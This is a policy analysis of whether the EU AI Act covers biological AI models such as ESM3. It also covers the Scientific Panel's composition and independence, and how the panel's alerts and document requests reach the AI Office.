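Even if the argument about language succeeded, it would not be enough to make a biological model general-purpose, because the guidelines exclude a model that passes the test but can perform only a narrow set of tasks. The dispute therefore depends on whether the model can perform a wide enough range of tasks, which Hopkins's other argument addresses.

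She points out that ESM3 stores a great deal of biological knowledge and relates sequence, structure and function, which resembles the abilities the Commission values in language models. According to Qureshi and colleagues, ESM3 can generate new sequences, predict structures, find a sequence that folds into a given shape, annotate function and refine a design over several rounds. It needs little retraining for each task. ESM3 also has more parameters than recital 98 requires. The Act does not say whether tasks within one field can be distinct enough to meet its definition of a general-purpose model.

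The Commission's examples support a narrower reading. A model trained specifically to model "weather patterns or physical systems" is out of scope even at 10^24 FLOP, and so is one that plays chess. Qureshi and colleagues think ESM3 closely matches these examples. But the Commission excludes such models on the condition that they can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. A defender of the broad reading can reply that annotating a protein and designing one are much less alike than predicting rain and predicting wind.

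Hopkins also argues that narrow biological models should qualify as general-purpose if their outputs are useful to other models, as when one model generates a viral genome and another predicts how virulent the virus would be. Combining models this way is a real safety concern, but usefulness to other models is a poor test of generality. Almost any scientific program produces output that another program can use, and the Act already treats integration into other systems as a separate requirement.

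The argument for exclusion therefore describes the Commission's present approach accurately, but its interpretation of the Act can be challenged on generality. A provider that relied on the guidelines to conclude that ESM3 was out of scope would have a reasonable defence. The Commission could change its approach without new legislation by revising the guidelines. Hopkins prefers this to decisions on single models, which could be inconsistent and would miss any model that nobody brought to the AI Office's attention. Qureshi and colleagues think designating ESM3 would be the easiest short-term remedy, ideally followed by a revision of the guidelines. They also consider amending the Act so that a model could have systemic risk without being general-purpose, adding biological models to the EU's export controls, and using other laws such as the proposed Biotech Act.

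Even if ESM3 were general-purpose, the Commission would have to show that its capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models. Qureshi and colleagues infer that they do from ESM3's quality as a protein model and its possible use in an attack. The standard rises as models improve, because the Commission compares a model with the best ones available at the time. If OpenAI's claims about protein design by its general-purpose models are right, a protein model from 2024 is now harder to place among the most advanced models than it was on release.

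### Research models

The Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research, development or prototyping until they reach the market. Since universities build most biological AI models, these exceptions could remove more of them from the AI Office's reach than the dispute about language does.

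Hopkins considers the exemption narrow and thinks the largest ESM3 model falls outside it because that model is also a commercial product. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. A company that rents out access clearly does this, while a university group that posts its weights for other scientists probably does not. The answer is less clear if the group's spin-off company later sells services based on the same weights.

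The rules may also apply to models that a company never releases. The European Commission counts a general-purpose model as placed on the market if the provider uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others. A drug company that ran a general-purpose model only on its own computers might therefore have duties under the Act, unless the research exemption covered that use.

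The open-source exemption would be of little help to EvolutionaryScale if ESM3 were in scope. It relieves providers of some documentation duties when anyone may freely use, change and redistribute the model. A licence that allows only non-commercial use does not qualify, and Qureshi and colleagues describe ESM3-Open as free for academic and research purposes. The company would have until 2 August 2027 to comply, which is the deadline given in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025.

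The research exemption in its present form is hard to defend on biosecurity grounds. It depends on why somebody built a model, even though the danger comes from what the model can do and who can get it. If a university published the weights of a capable virus model, anyone could download them, whatever its developers had intended.

### Reasons to leave narrow models out

Legal certainty is one good reason to leave narrow models out. A developer can estimate its training computation and knows whether its model writes text, but it cannot calculate how general the model is within biology. A small research group would have to pay a lawyer for an uncertain opinion on that question. The Commission chose simple conditions because so many developers have to work out whether the rules apply to them.

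The ordinary duties would also do little for safety. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The summary might reveal that a developer had trained on viruses, but the other duties would do almost nothing to prevent misuse. Only the rules for systemic risk require providers to evaluate and reduce dangers such as help with biological weapons. In response to worries about the burden on science, Hopkins points out that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties. But the ordinary duties would still apply to every general-purpose provider that has no exemption.

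Even the strict duties fit biological models badly. They include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model produce something dangerous. With a biological model, a successful test could itself create a new hazard, so if the Commission applied the chatbot rules unchanged, it could cause some of the harm it wanted to prevent. Hopkins (2025) suggested in a February talk, *Governance Challenges of Biological AI Models*, that developers might need to assess the risks of a biological model before they build it.

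The evidence that biological models cause harm is also weak, as Peppin and colleagues found. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that they made no measurements. They reply to Peppin and colleagues that small improvements at several steps add up. If the steps are independent and a model makes success 20% more likely at each of the four, the chance of completing all seven rises by a factor of 1.2^4, or about 2.1. However, nobody has established that ESM3 helps that much at any step.

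These reasons weigh more heavily against a broad rule for large biological models than against action on a single model when the evidence is strong. Unfortunately, the Act allows action on a dangerous model only if the model is general, and a dangerous biological model need not be. A small model built only to predict immune escape, which several of RAND's Red-rated tools can do, would be narrow on any reading, so neither of Hopkins's proposals would clearly bring it under the Act.

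### The American threshold for biological data

The United States once had a reporting rule that applied to biological models whether or not they were general-purpose. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on the training, security and safety testing of certain powerful models. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

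Under this rule, nobody would have had to decide whether proteins are a language. The largest ESM3 model exceeded the biological threshold about tenfold. On the estimate above, ESM3-Open would have been exempt, and so would a small model trained on dangerous virus data. The word "primarily" left another gap, because the order would have applied to a language model with a fifth of its training data from biology only if the model reached 10^26 operations.

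The order only required reports, so a low threshold burdened developers less than it would under a law that restricted release. The threshold was also easy to change. In her February 2025 talk, Hopkins advised legislators to keep such numbers out of statutes and put them in regulations, which officials can update quickly. The EU has partly done this. The 10^25 figure is in the Act, but the Commission can adjust it, and the 10^23 figure is only in the guidelines. The Commission could add a threshold for biological data to the guidelines, though it would still have to explain why the models above it were general-purpose.

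### Language models with biological training

The classification is easier when a biological model is built from a general-purpose language model. Suppose a company takes an open model of this kind, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and trains it further on protein and virus sequences with another 10^23 FLOP. The resulting model can still hold a conversation and write software, so it remains general-purpose. If the extra training had removed those abilities and left only sequence design, the company could argue that the model had become narrow.

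Responsibility for the new biological abilities is harder to assign. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training computation. Here that would be 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The company used about 2% of the original computation, so it would normally have no duties as a provider, even if the model had become much better at designing viral proteins.

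The result would be different if the original developer had done the same training, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to its model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer would have to update its documentation and, if the model already had systemic risk, assess the new abilities. The one-third rule suits ordinary adaptations, such as a chatbot for an insurance company, but it fits biology poorly because a fairly small amount of the right data can restore a dangerous ability. The figure is only indicative, so the AI Office could still argue that a small modification had changed the risk significantly, though it would need biologists to show this.

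### What the panel could do about a protein model

The Scientific Panel can issue a qualified alert about a language model with biological abilities, because the model is general-purpose. A model that handles only sequences and structures may not be general-purpose, and the panel would have to address that question even if it showed that the danger was serious. It could argue in the alert that the model is general-purpose, but the AI Office would have to accept that argument before the Commission could designate the model.

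The panel's tasks also include advising on classification, so it could give an opinion on whether a model such as ESM3 is general-purpose without first claiming that the model poses a particular risk. It could also press for a change to the guidelines when the European Commission reviews them, as the Commission encourages the panel and other bodies to contribute. A revision would affect every similar model, and providers would know about it before they released their next models.

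To help assess generality, the panel's biologists could establish how many tasks a protein model performs well without retraining and how similar those tasks are. The Court of Justice could still reject the panel's and the Commission's conclusion about whether the tasks amount to a "wide range", because that is a legal question.

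## The EU scientific panel: members, independence and tasks

The Scientific Panel can assess a protein model only if some of its members understand proteins. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, choosing them mainly for their knowledge of AI. At least two specialise in biosecurity, which is enough to staff one biological task, but the panel would have few replacements if either were busy or had a conflict of interest.

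### How the Commission set up the panel

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* contains the panel's main rules. For each two-year term, the European Commission decides how many experts it needs, up to 60, and invites applications. The first call closed in September 2025. Members can serve further terms. Applicants who meet the criteria but do not get a seat go on a reserve list, which the Commission can use to replace members who leave early.

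The members recommend a chair and a vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. According to the European Commission, the members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly run the panel's secretariat. The secretariat checks members for conflicts of interest and handles requests for the panel's help. The panel votes on its own rules of procedure, but the secretariat proposes them and must agree to them. The AI Office therefore has a good deal of influence over the body that advises it. The members have some protection, because the AI Act forbids them to seek or take instructions from anyone, and they can start work on a qualified alert without a request.

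### Tasks

Article 68(3) of the Act lists the panel's tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that most of them concern general-purpose models. Members warn the AI Office about systemic risks and help develop benchmarks and other ways to test what models can do. They also advise on how to classify models and contribute to tools and templates.

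The panel's other tasks extend beyond general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which check products and AI systems for compliance, can ask for the panel's help, including in cross-border cases. The panel also assists the AI Office with the Union safeguard procedure, which deals with disputes over a national authority's measures against an AI system.

A small country's authority might, for example, have to check a system that interprets patients' genomes but have no geneticist on its staff. If the Act covers the system, the authority could ask for a panel member. The AI Office would have two weeks to decide whether the request was necessary and proportionate, and would have to consider whether the panel could still help other countries. The panel could therefore help with specialised biological systems even if they aren't classed as general-purpose. This route would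 rarely help with a virus model whose weights a university has posted online, because a file of weights is probably not an AI system under the Act.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but does not appear to have changed Article 68. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, new bans and simpler paperwork for smaller companies, but does not mention the panel. In November the Commission still described the panel's legal basis and main tasks as it had before the Omnibus. This is good evidence but not proof, because a short summary could leave out a minor amendment.

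### The AI Board and the Advisory Forum

The AI Board, one of two other bodies that advise on the Act, has one representative from each member state and helps governments apply the Act consistently. The Commission consults it on the size of the Scientific Panel.

The Advisory Forum represents people with a stake in the rules. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), its members come from academia, civil society and industry, including startups. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have a permanent role, as do standardisation bodies. GRIP's *EU appoints members to AI Act scientific and advisory groups* gives the forum's membership as 174. An employee of an AI company can sit on the forum but not on the panel. A protein-design company could use the forum to argue that a rule is unworkable, but the forum cannot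 issue a qualified alert about a model.

### How many members know biology

At least two panel members have their main post or published work in biology, chemistry or biosecurity. This count excludes members who mainly apply AI to health care. Jassi Pannu, whose proposals for testing biological models were discussed earlier, is a physician, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Jassi Pannu, MD*. Cassidy Nelson, also a physician, has led biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which produced the Global Risk Index with RAND.

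The count of two is a minimum, because people can have expertise outside their main post. Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, works on AI policy but has a doctorate in genomics. A broader rule would add Katarzyna Wac, whose expertise is in AI and digital health, according to the University of Geneva's *Katarzyna Wac selected as a leading expert* (2026). That expertise is useful, but not for judging what a model can do with a viral protein.

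Machine learning is much better represented. ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine learning researchers, reports that ten of the 60 members are its affiliates. Pannu and Nelson know the threats and the policy, but answering a hard question about a protein model might also require someone who has trained such models, or a structural biologist who can tell whether a design is likely to fold.

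The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) helps explain the shortage. It required applicants to show expertise in at least one of eight areas. Only one area included biological risk, within an item on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That area also covered manipulation, loss of control and discrimination, so the Commission could fill it without choosing a biologist.

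Applicants also needed "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. A virologist with 30 years of laboratory experience but no work on AI would not have qualified. The requirement is reasonable for a panel that will spend most of its time on language models, but it excludes some of the people a regulator would most want to consult about a dangerous virus design.

### Three people for each task

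After consulting the panel's chair, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur to lead each task and two contributors, so the full panel does not work on every question. The Commission considers members' expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and any security concerns. It must also consult members before appointing them, and members can volunteer.

If the AI Office asked whether ESM3 was a general-purpose model, a sensible team would include a machine-learning researcher, a lawyer and someone who could judge how much the model's biological tasks differ. Pannu or Nelson could fill the last role, leaving the other free to help if a national authority had to deal with a genetics system at the same time. A third biological request would have to wait or go to people who know less about the subject.

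The system can assign scarce specialists where they are most useful, but it cannot supply a specialist the panel lacks, because only members can become rapporteurs or contributors. All 60 seats are full, so people on the reserve list can join only when a member leaves. The Commission must then aim for continuity of expertise, so a biologist could not easily replace a cybersecurity specialist.

The regulation refers to requests that market surveillance authorities send to the scientific panel. The corresponding passage in the call for applications instead mentions requests "from the scientific panel for additional expertise", which sounds like a way to bring in outsiders. Relying on the call would be unwise because the regulation is the binding text.

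Public hearings are a partial remedy. If at least three members want one, the chair may ask the secretariat to arrange it. The panel could then question a structural biologist, for example. Because the secretariat has to publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, a hearing would suit a debate about how to measure generality, but not a discussion of which mutations a virus model predicts dangerously well. The biologist also could not see confidential documents obtained from a provider at the panel's request, because only the rapporteur and contributors may read them.

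The Commission could fix this properly in its call for the next term, expected to begin in mid-2028, by reserving a few seats for experts in biology and chemistry and dropping the requirement that they have previously worked on AI.

### Nationality and expertise

The Commission should appoint between one and three nationals of each EU member state, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, the three non-EU countries in the European Economic Area (EEA). Nationals of these 30 countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel. They hold 49 seats on the Commission's list, one more than the minimum. Each of the 30 countries except Liechtenstein has at least one member, and seven have three.

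The nationality quotas appear to restrict the panel's biosecurity expertise. The Commission lists Pannu under Canada and Nelson under Australia, so both biosecurity specialists count towards the one-fifth limit on members from outside the EEA. On a 60-member panel that limit is 12, and the panel already has 11. The Commission could therefore appoint only one more biosecurity expert from a country such as the United States or the United Kingdom without removing another non-EEA member. The limits for individual countries apply only if the panel can still cover the relevant fields well enough, but the one-fifth limit has no such exception.

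The quotas are less restrictive in practice because they depend on members' nationality, not where they work. The University of Essex's *Professor Haris Mouratidis appointed to European Union AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026) announces the appointment of the panel's only member for Greece. Mantas Mazeika fills one of Lithuania's places while working for an American nonprofit, as the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed* (2026) reports. The three members named in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Selected to serve on the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* have links to a German institute but count as nationals of Egypt, Ukraine and China. The Commission could likewise recruit a Danish protein designer working in Boston.

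The same flexibility weakens the case for quotas. Someone who has built a career abroad may know little about the problems regulators face at home. Different nationalities also don't guarantee different outlooks. The University of Cambridge lists three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence as panel members, and all five come from different countries.

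After giving one seat to each of the 29 countries that have a member, the Commission still had 31 seats to fill. Europe has many biologists, and the Commission could have given several of these seats to them. The criteria in the call probably limited the number of biologists on the panel more than the quotas did.

### Independence from AI companies

Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The regulation rules out any employment or contract with a provider "which could affect" a member's independence. The call omitted that qualification and applied the ban from the time of application. Someone who had left an AI company a month before applying was therefore eligible to apply, but would have to declare the job.

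Applicants complete a declaration of interests covering jobs, consultancy, advisory roles and research support over the previous five years. They also list significant investments, intellectual property, public positions they have defended, and relevant interests of their spouse, parents and children. Research support includes non-financial help, so applicants should declare free computing time that a cloud company gave their laboratory. The Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints.

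A declared interest does not automatically disqualify an applicant. If Commission staff find a conflict, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as a bar on drafting or voting on certain opinions.

Before the selection began, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) had argued for a stricter approach in a letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024). ICCL argued that AI companies had spent so much on think tanks and universities that the Commission could not manage conflicts of interest and would have to avoid them altogether. It also warned that providers could get decisions overturned in court if the experts were not objectively impartial. It cited as a precedent D&A Pharma, a March 2024 judgment in which a drug company's challenge succeeded.

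The legal warning matters because a court could annul a justified restriction on a dangerous model if an expert with a conflict of interest had helped prepare it. ICCL was also confident that the Commission would easily find enough excellent academics without conflicts. This is more plausible for AI in general than for protein design, where many of the people able to assess a model build models themselves. If the Commission could not find enough, ICCL suggested considering experts with conflicts for the Advisory Forum. They could give general advice there but not serve as rapporteurs for the panel.

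### A biologist whose laboratory releases models

A university biologist's laboratory might design proteins and post its model weights online for other scientists. Because the university employs her, the ban would apply to her if the university were a provider. The AI Act is unlikely to cover a model released in this way, so the university is probably not a provider, which helps to make her eligible for the panel.

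The answer is less clear if the laboratory also runs a website where hospitals use the model to interpret patients' mutations. The university might then be the provider of an AI system, and its employee could not serve under a strict reading of the call. That reading would exclude too many people, because most panel members are academics and universities may put many kinds of AI systems into service under their own names. The regulation's wording is better because it lets the Commission consider whether her relationship with the provider could affect her independence. If she had a consulting contract with a company that sold access to her model, the Commission should turn her down.

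If she joined the panel, she would have to declare any relevant patents, grants and significant shareholdings. She should take no part in a task about her own model or a close competitor's, since a harsh opinion on a rival model could bring users to hers. Shared base models are harder to deal with because an opinion on one family, such as ESM, could affect laboratories across the field. Excluding everyone with a link to that family would remove many of the people who understand it best.

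An expert whose laboratory builds protein models could reasonably help design tests for them, provided her interests were public. She should not help decide which of them fall under the rules, because her laboratory might have to bear the cost of complying. Someone who does not build such models should lead that task and question her at a hearing if necessary.

### Pay and ties to the AI Office

Members receive fees only when they act as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested. For other panel work, the Commission reimburses their travel. A member who prepared an alert on her own initiative would earn nothing for it. This avoids giving experts a financial reason to raise alarms, but it also lets the AI Office decide which work is paid. Without a request from the Office, the few biosecurity specialists might have to examine an unfamiliar protein model in their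 spare time or persuade their employers to pay for it. The regulation is unclear about whether members can claim a fee when a national authority makes the request and the AI Office only approves it.

Independence from the AI Office matters too, because the panel's advice is worth more as a second opinion if the people who write it do not also advise the office that receives it. By the end of July 2026, the office had appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. In November he was still on the Commission's list of panel members. The ban on ties with providers does not prevent a member from holding both roles, but the Commission can avoid the problem by having other members write the advice.

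### The panel's record by late 2026

The panel held its first meeting before the end of July. A special meeting on 9 October covered incidents in which people had lost control of AI models, and technical developments in model monitoring and self-improving AI. None of the meeting's announced topics was specifically about biology. The panel first met in person on 23 November, in Brussels, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

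In early November, the Commission's page for the panel contained no rules of procedure or opinions. The secretariat must publish both without undue delay, but the regulation lets it withhold opinions that would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. The panel may therefore have given advice that has not been published.

These exceptions do not clearly cover details that could help someone make a pathogen. The call refers to the broader exceptions in the EU's law on access to documents, which include public security. The Commission would probably rely on those to withhold the hazardous parts of an opinion. It could still publish the panel's conclusion and the general reasons for it, so that developers of similar models would know what to expect.

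## How the panel's advice reaches the EU AI Office and what it can set off

The Scientific Panel has no direct power over AI companies. Only the European Commission can demand documents from a provider, have its model tested or restrict the model's availability, and the AI Office prepares those decisions. The panel's influence depends on how its advice reaches the AI Office and how free the Office is to ignore it.

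The AI Act and the European Commission's implementing regulation of March 2025 provide four formal routes for the panel's advice. Panel members can send a qualified alert or ask for a provider's documents. The Commission can appoint a member to evaluate a model, and a national market surveillance authority can ask the panel for help.

| Route | Who starts it | Who decides | Time limit | Reasons for a refusal |
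|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | More than half of the panel's members | AI Office | Two weeks | Not required |
| Request for a provider's documents | A rapporteur with the support of a third of the members | AI Office, then the Commission | Two weeks for the AI Office | Required |
| Evaluation of a model by a panel member | Commission | Commission | None in the regulation | Not applicable |
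| Help for a national authority | The authority | AI Office | Two weeks | Required |

The two weeks start only when the AI Office has a complete file. It can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the file then counts as incomplete until the answer arrives. The regulation does not limit how often the AI Office may ask.

### Qualified alerts

The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The panel does not have to prove its suspicion, but the alert has to set out the facts and the panel's reasons and name a contact point for the provider. The panel may add information it has gathered itself.

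The line about the contact point refers to a model "with systemic risk". A provider whose model is not yet in that class might argue that the panel cannot issue an alert about it. This argument is weak because one purpose of an alert is to show that a model belongs in the class.

An alert needs a simple majority of all members, or 31 of 60. If only 45 members took part, 31 of them (69%) would still have to agree. The panel's rules of procedure may allow votes by silence, in which a proposal passes unless members object before a deadline. This would suit routine business but would be a poor basis for an alert, because the provider could later argue that a majority had never decided to issue it.

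Once it has the alert, the AI Office decides whether to use its powers under the Act to demand information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), or seek measures such as extra safeguards or a restriction on availability (Article 93). It must inform the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, before it acts, but does not need the Board's approval. If it goes ahead, the secretariat consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures.

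If the AI Office decides against any measure, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not require it to explain why. This is strange, since the AI Office must give reasons when it refuses a document request or turns down a national authority. Without reasons, the panel cannot know whether the AI Office found the evidence thin or thought that the Act did not cover the model. The panel could respond to the first objection with better evidence, while the second might call for an opinion on classification. The AI Office would lose very little by giving the panel its reasons in confidence.

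### Requests for a provider's documents

A rapporteur may need material that a provider has not published, such as a full list of training data or the results of internal tests. She can ask the AI Office to obtain it if at least a third of the panel's members authorise her. She has to show that she cannot do her task without the material and that she is asking for no more than she needs.

The AI Office weighs her request against the provider's interest in protecting trade secrets. If it agrees with her, it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission to demand the documents, so even a justified request does not guarantee that the Commission will demand them.

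The rapporteur and the two contributors are the only panel members who may read the documents the provider sends. They have access for a limited time and must promise to use the documents only for the purpose they stated. The AI Office can still withhold them if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

Because of these restrictions, at least 28 of the 31 members who must vote for an alert will not have seen the provider's documents and will have to trust their colleagues' account of them. This may matter less than it seems for a biological model, since most of the panel could not judge a list of virus datasets anyway.

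### Evidence that only the AI Office can obtain

The panel may need a provider's documents to justify an alert, but it can get them only through the AI Office. Members can start work on an alert whenever they like, but only a rapporteur can ask for documents, and members cannot appoint one themselves. One article of the regulation gives the Commission the power to appoint a rapporteur, but another implies that this power belongs to the secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run. An AI Office that did not want to examine a model could therefore keep the panel from obtaining evidence and then close the alert because the evidence was weak.

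The panel can issue an alert without first obtaining the provider's documents. It can base the alert on published papers, members' own tests of a publicly available model, or what it learns at a hearing. It can also send the alert first and urge the AI Office to demand the documents, since an alert can lead to a demand for information, among other measures.

A document request needs 11 fewer votes than an alert, and the AI Office has to justify a refusal, so the panel should usually ask for the documents first if it has time. But if a company is about to publish the weights of a worrying model, the panel should send the alert at once, because a demand for documents could arrive after thousands of people had downloaded the model.

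The panel depends most on the AI Office when a model runs only on the company's servers. Members can download and test an open model, but with a hosted model they see only the answers the company's filters let through.

People in the industry can also supply information directly to the AI Office. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for engineers, contractors and others with inside knowledge of a provider. An employee who saw her company add virus data to a language model could use this channel. Companies that build products on another provider's general-purpose model have a separate channel for complaints about that provider. The AI Office could act on such a report without waiting for an alert from the panel, but the regulation does not oblige it to show the panel the report.

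### Evaluations and help for national authorities

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. The panel cannot order an evaluation, but an alert may prompt one. An evaluator can get much more access than a rapporteur, because the Commission may require the provider to give access to the model itself.

Before appointing a panel member to evaluate a model, the Commission has to consider whether the work could compromise that person's current task for the panel. If so, another member takes over the panel task. The panel has only two known biosecurity specialists, so this could quickly leave it without that expertise. The regulation does not address whether a member who campaigned for an alert can test the same model impartially. The Commission should consider that too, because a provider facing a restriction would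 probably raise it in court.

Under Article 92, the Commission can also appoint independent experts from outside the panel. A structural biologist who is not on the panel could therefore help evaluate a protein-designing language model if she met the Act's requirements on independence and AI expertise.

A national authority that wants the panel's help must explain what it needs and why, and may ask only in connection with its market surveillance under the Act. If the AI Office accepts the request, the Commission must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors. For the panel's other tasks, the Commission decides whether to appoint a team. The national authority receives the advice and makes its own decision about the product. A panel member who helped examine a hospital's genome software could therefore influence a binding decision without the Commission having to adopt any measure.

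### A worked case

The language model from the earlier example had 6 × 10^24 FLOP of original training and another 10^23 on protein and virus sequences. This time, suppose one company did all the training. The total is 61% of the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and the model is still general-purpose. Customers use it through the company's servers. In a paper, the company reports that the model is good at predicting which mutations help a family of human viruses evade immunity, but says little about the training data.

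Several panel members are worried. The events below are invented, but each step follows the regulation.

1. The Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to look into the model. It could decline, in which case nobody could request documents.
2. On day 0, the rapporteur asks for the list of training data with the support of 20 of the 60 members, exactly the third she needs. With 19 she could not have made the request.
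3. On day 10, the AI Office asks her to explain why the paper is not enough. She replies on day 31, which completes the file, and the AI Office accepts the request on day 45. It could have refused and given reasons.
4. On day 52, the Commission sends the company a demand with a 30-day deadline. The AI Office could have decided not to prepare one.
5. The company replies on day 82. The three members read the list and find laboratory measurements of immune escape in human viruses. The AI Office could have denied them access on security grounds.
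6. On day 110, 31 of the 60 members vote for an alert, and the panel sends it.
7. By day 124, the AI Office has to decide whether to act. It could close the alert without an explanation.

The whole process takes about four months, during which customers can keep using the model. If the panel had sent an alert based only on the published paper, the AI Office would have had to respond within two weeks of receiving a complete file. It might have closed the alert because nobody had seen the training data.

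The vote could be misleading, because some of the 29 members who did not support the alert may have doubted the science, while others may have accepted it but thought the Act was the wrong tool. The regulation does not require the panel to report the vote or the minority's reasons, but the AI Office would find both useful when it has only two weeks to evaluate the alert.

If the AI Office takes the alert seriously, the most important decision is whether the Commission designates the model as one with systemic risk under Article 52. Without that designation, the company's ordinary duties would not require it to assess biological dangers.

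The Commission may designate a model after an alert but does not have to. To do so, it would have to show, as with ESM3, that the model matched the most advanced models. The panel's biologists could try to show that it equals the best models at predicting viral mutations. The company would reply that it is far behind them at almost everything else. The Act is unclear on whether one exceptional ability is enough, so the process could end without a designation even if everyone accepted the panel's biological findings.

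The AI Office could meanwhile ask the company for more information under Article 91. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal commentary, such a request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the AI Office was satisfied with the replies, it could stop there.

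If the replies were insufficient, the AI Office could evaluate the model under Article 92. It could also evaluate a designated model to investigate systemic risk. The evaluators might test the company's model and an older one on harmless proteins, for the safety reasons discussed earlier. The AI Office could still decide that the difference between the two models' results was too small to justify further action.

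If the evaluation gave serious grounds for concern, Article 93 would allow the Commission to call for safeguards or restrict the model's availability in the EU. The Commission could also close the matter by accepting binding commitments from the company, such as offering the virus functions only to vetted laboratories. These measures could work because the company controls its servers and has not published the weights.

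The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which could be a large part of a biotechnology start-up's yearly income. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until it complied could hurt more than a single fine, and that he expected such orders to be more common than large fines in the first year.

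### What the public and governments can find out

The regulation requires the panel to work transparently but also binds its members to secrecy. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, subject to the exceptions described earlier, but the regulation has no rule on publishing alerts. The European Commission requires a secure interface for alerts, which suggests that it expected them to stay confidential at least at first, although an alert is arguably a type of recommendation and so covered by the duty to publish.

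Secrecy makes sense for an alert about an open biological model, because publishing it would show malicious users which model to download. Secrecy also protects a company from the damage a mistaken alert could do. But a panel member who thought the AI Office had wrongly closed an alert would not be allowed to use the provider's confidential documents to argue her case in public. The Commission could dismiss her if she did.

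Governments may not learn about a closed alert either. The AI Office reports regularly to the AI Board on document requests and how it decided them. It must also inform the Board before taking measures in response to an alert, but the regulation does not require it to mention alerts it closes. The AI Office could publish the number of alerts it receives and closes each year without naming any models. Those figures would show whether it was acting on the panel's alerts, without helping an attacker.

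### The Commission's plan for the first year

The Commission originally expected the panel's alerts to fill a gap in enforcement. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission gained its full powers to enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the alerts to monitor models during that year. The Commission believed that the AI Office could already use them to assess models' capabilities and systemic risks, although it had few formal means of enforcement. The plan was also meant to encourage companies to adopt the EU's voluntary code of practice.

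The Commission had the idea early enough but took too long to recruit the panel, which it did not appoint until 1 June 2026. For ten of the twelve months nobody could issue an alert, and in the other two the new panel had barely begun to meet. Even if the panel had issued an alert in July, the AI Office could not yet have compelled a provider to answer.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

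The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right, because he is a lawyer who represents providers and was well placed to know.

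One set of requests covered model security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It was mainly about copyright, but the summaries could also help biosecurity specialists if they showed that a company had trained on virus data. Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding despite the title, and the Commission can fine a model provider that ignores one.

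Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission did not name the companies at first. In October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed to the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. In dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), she says that the current risks are mainly in cybersecurity and mentions the development of biological weapons as a more serious future danger.

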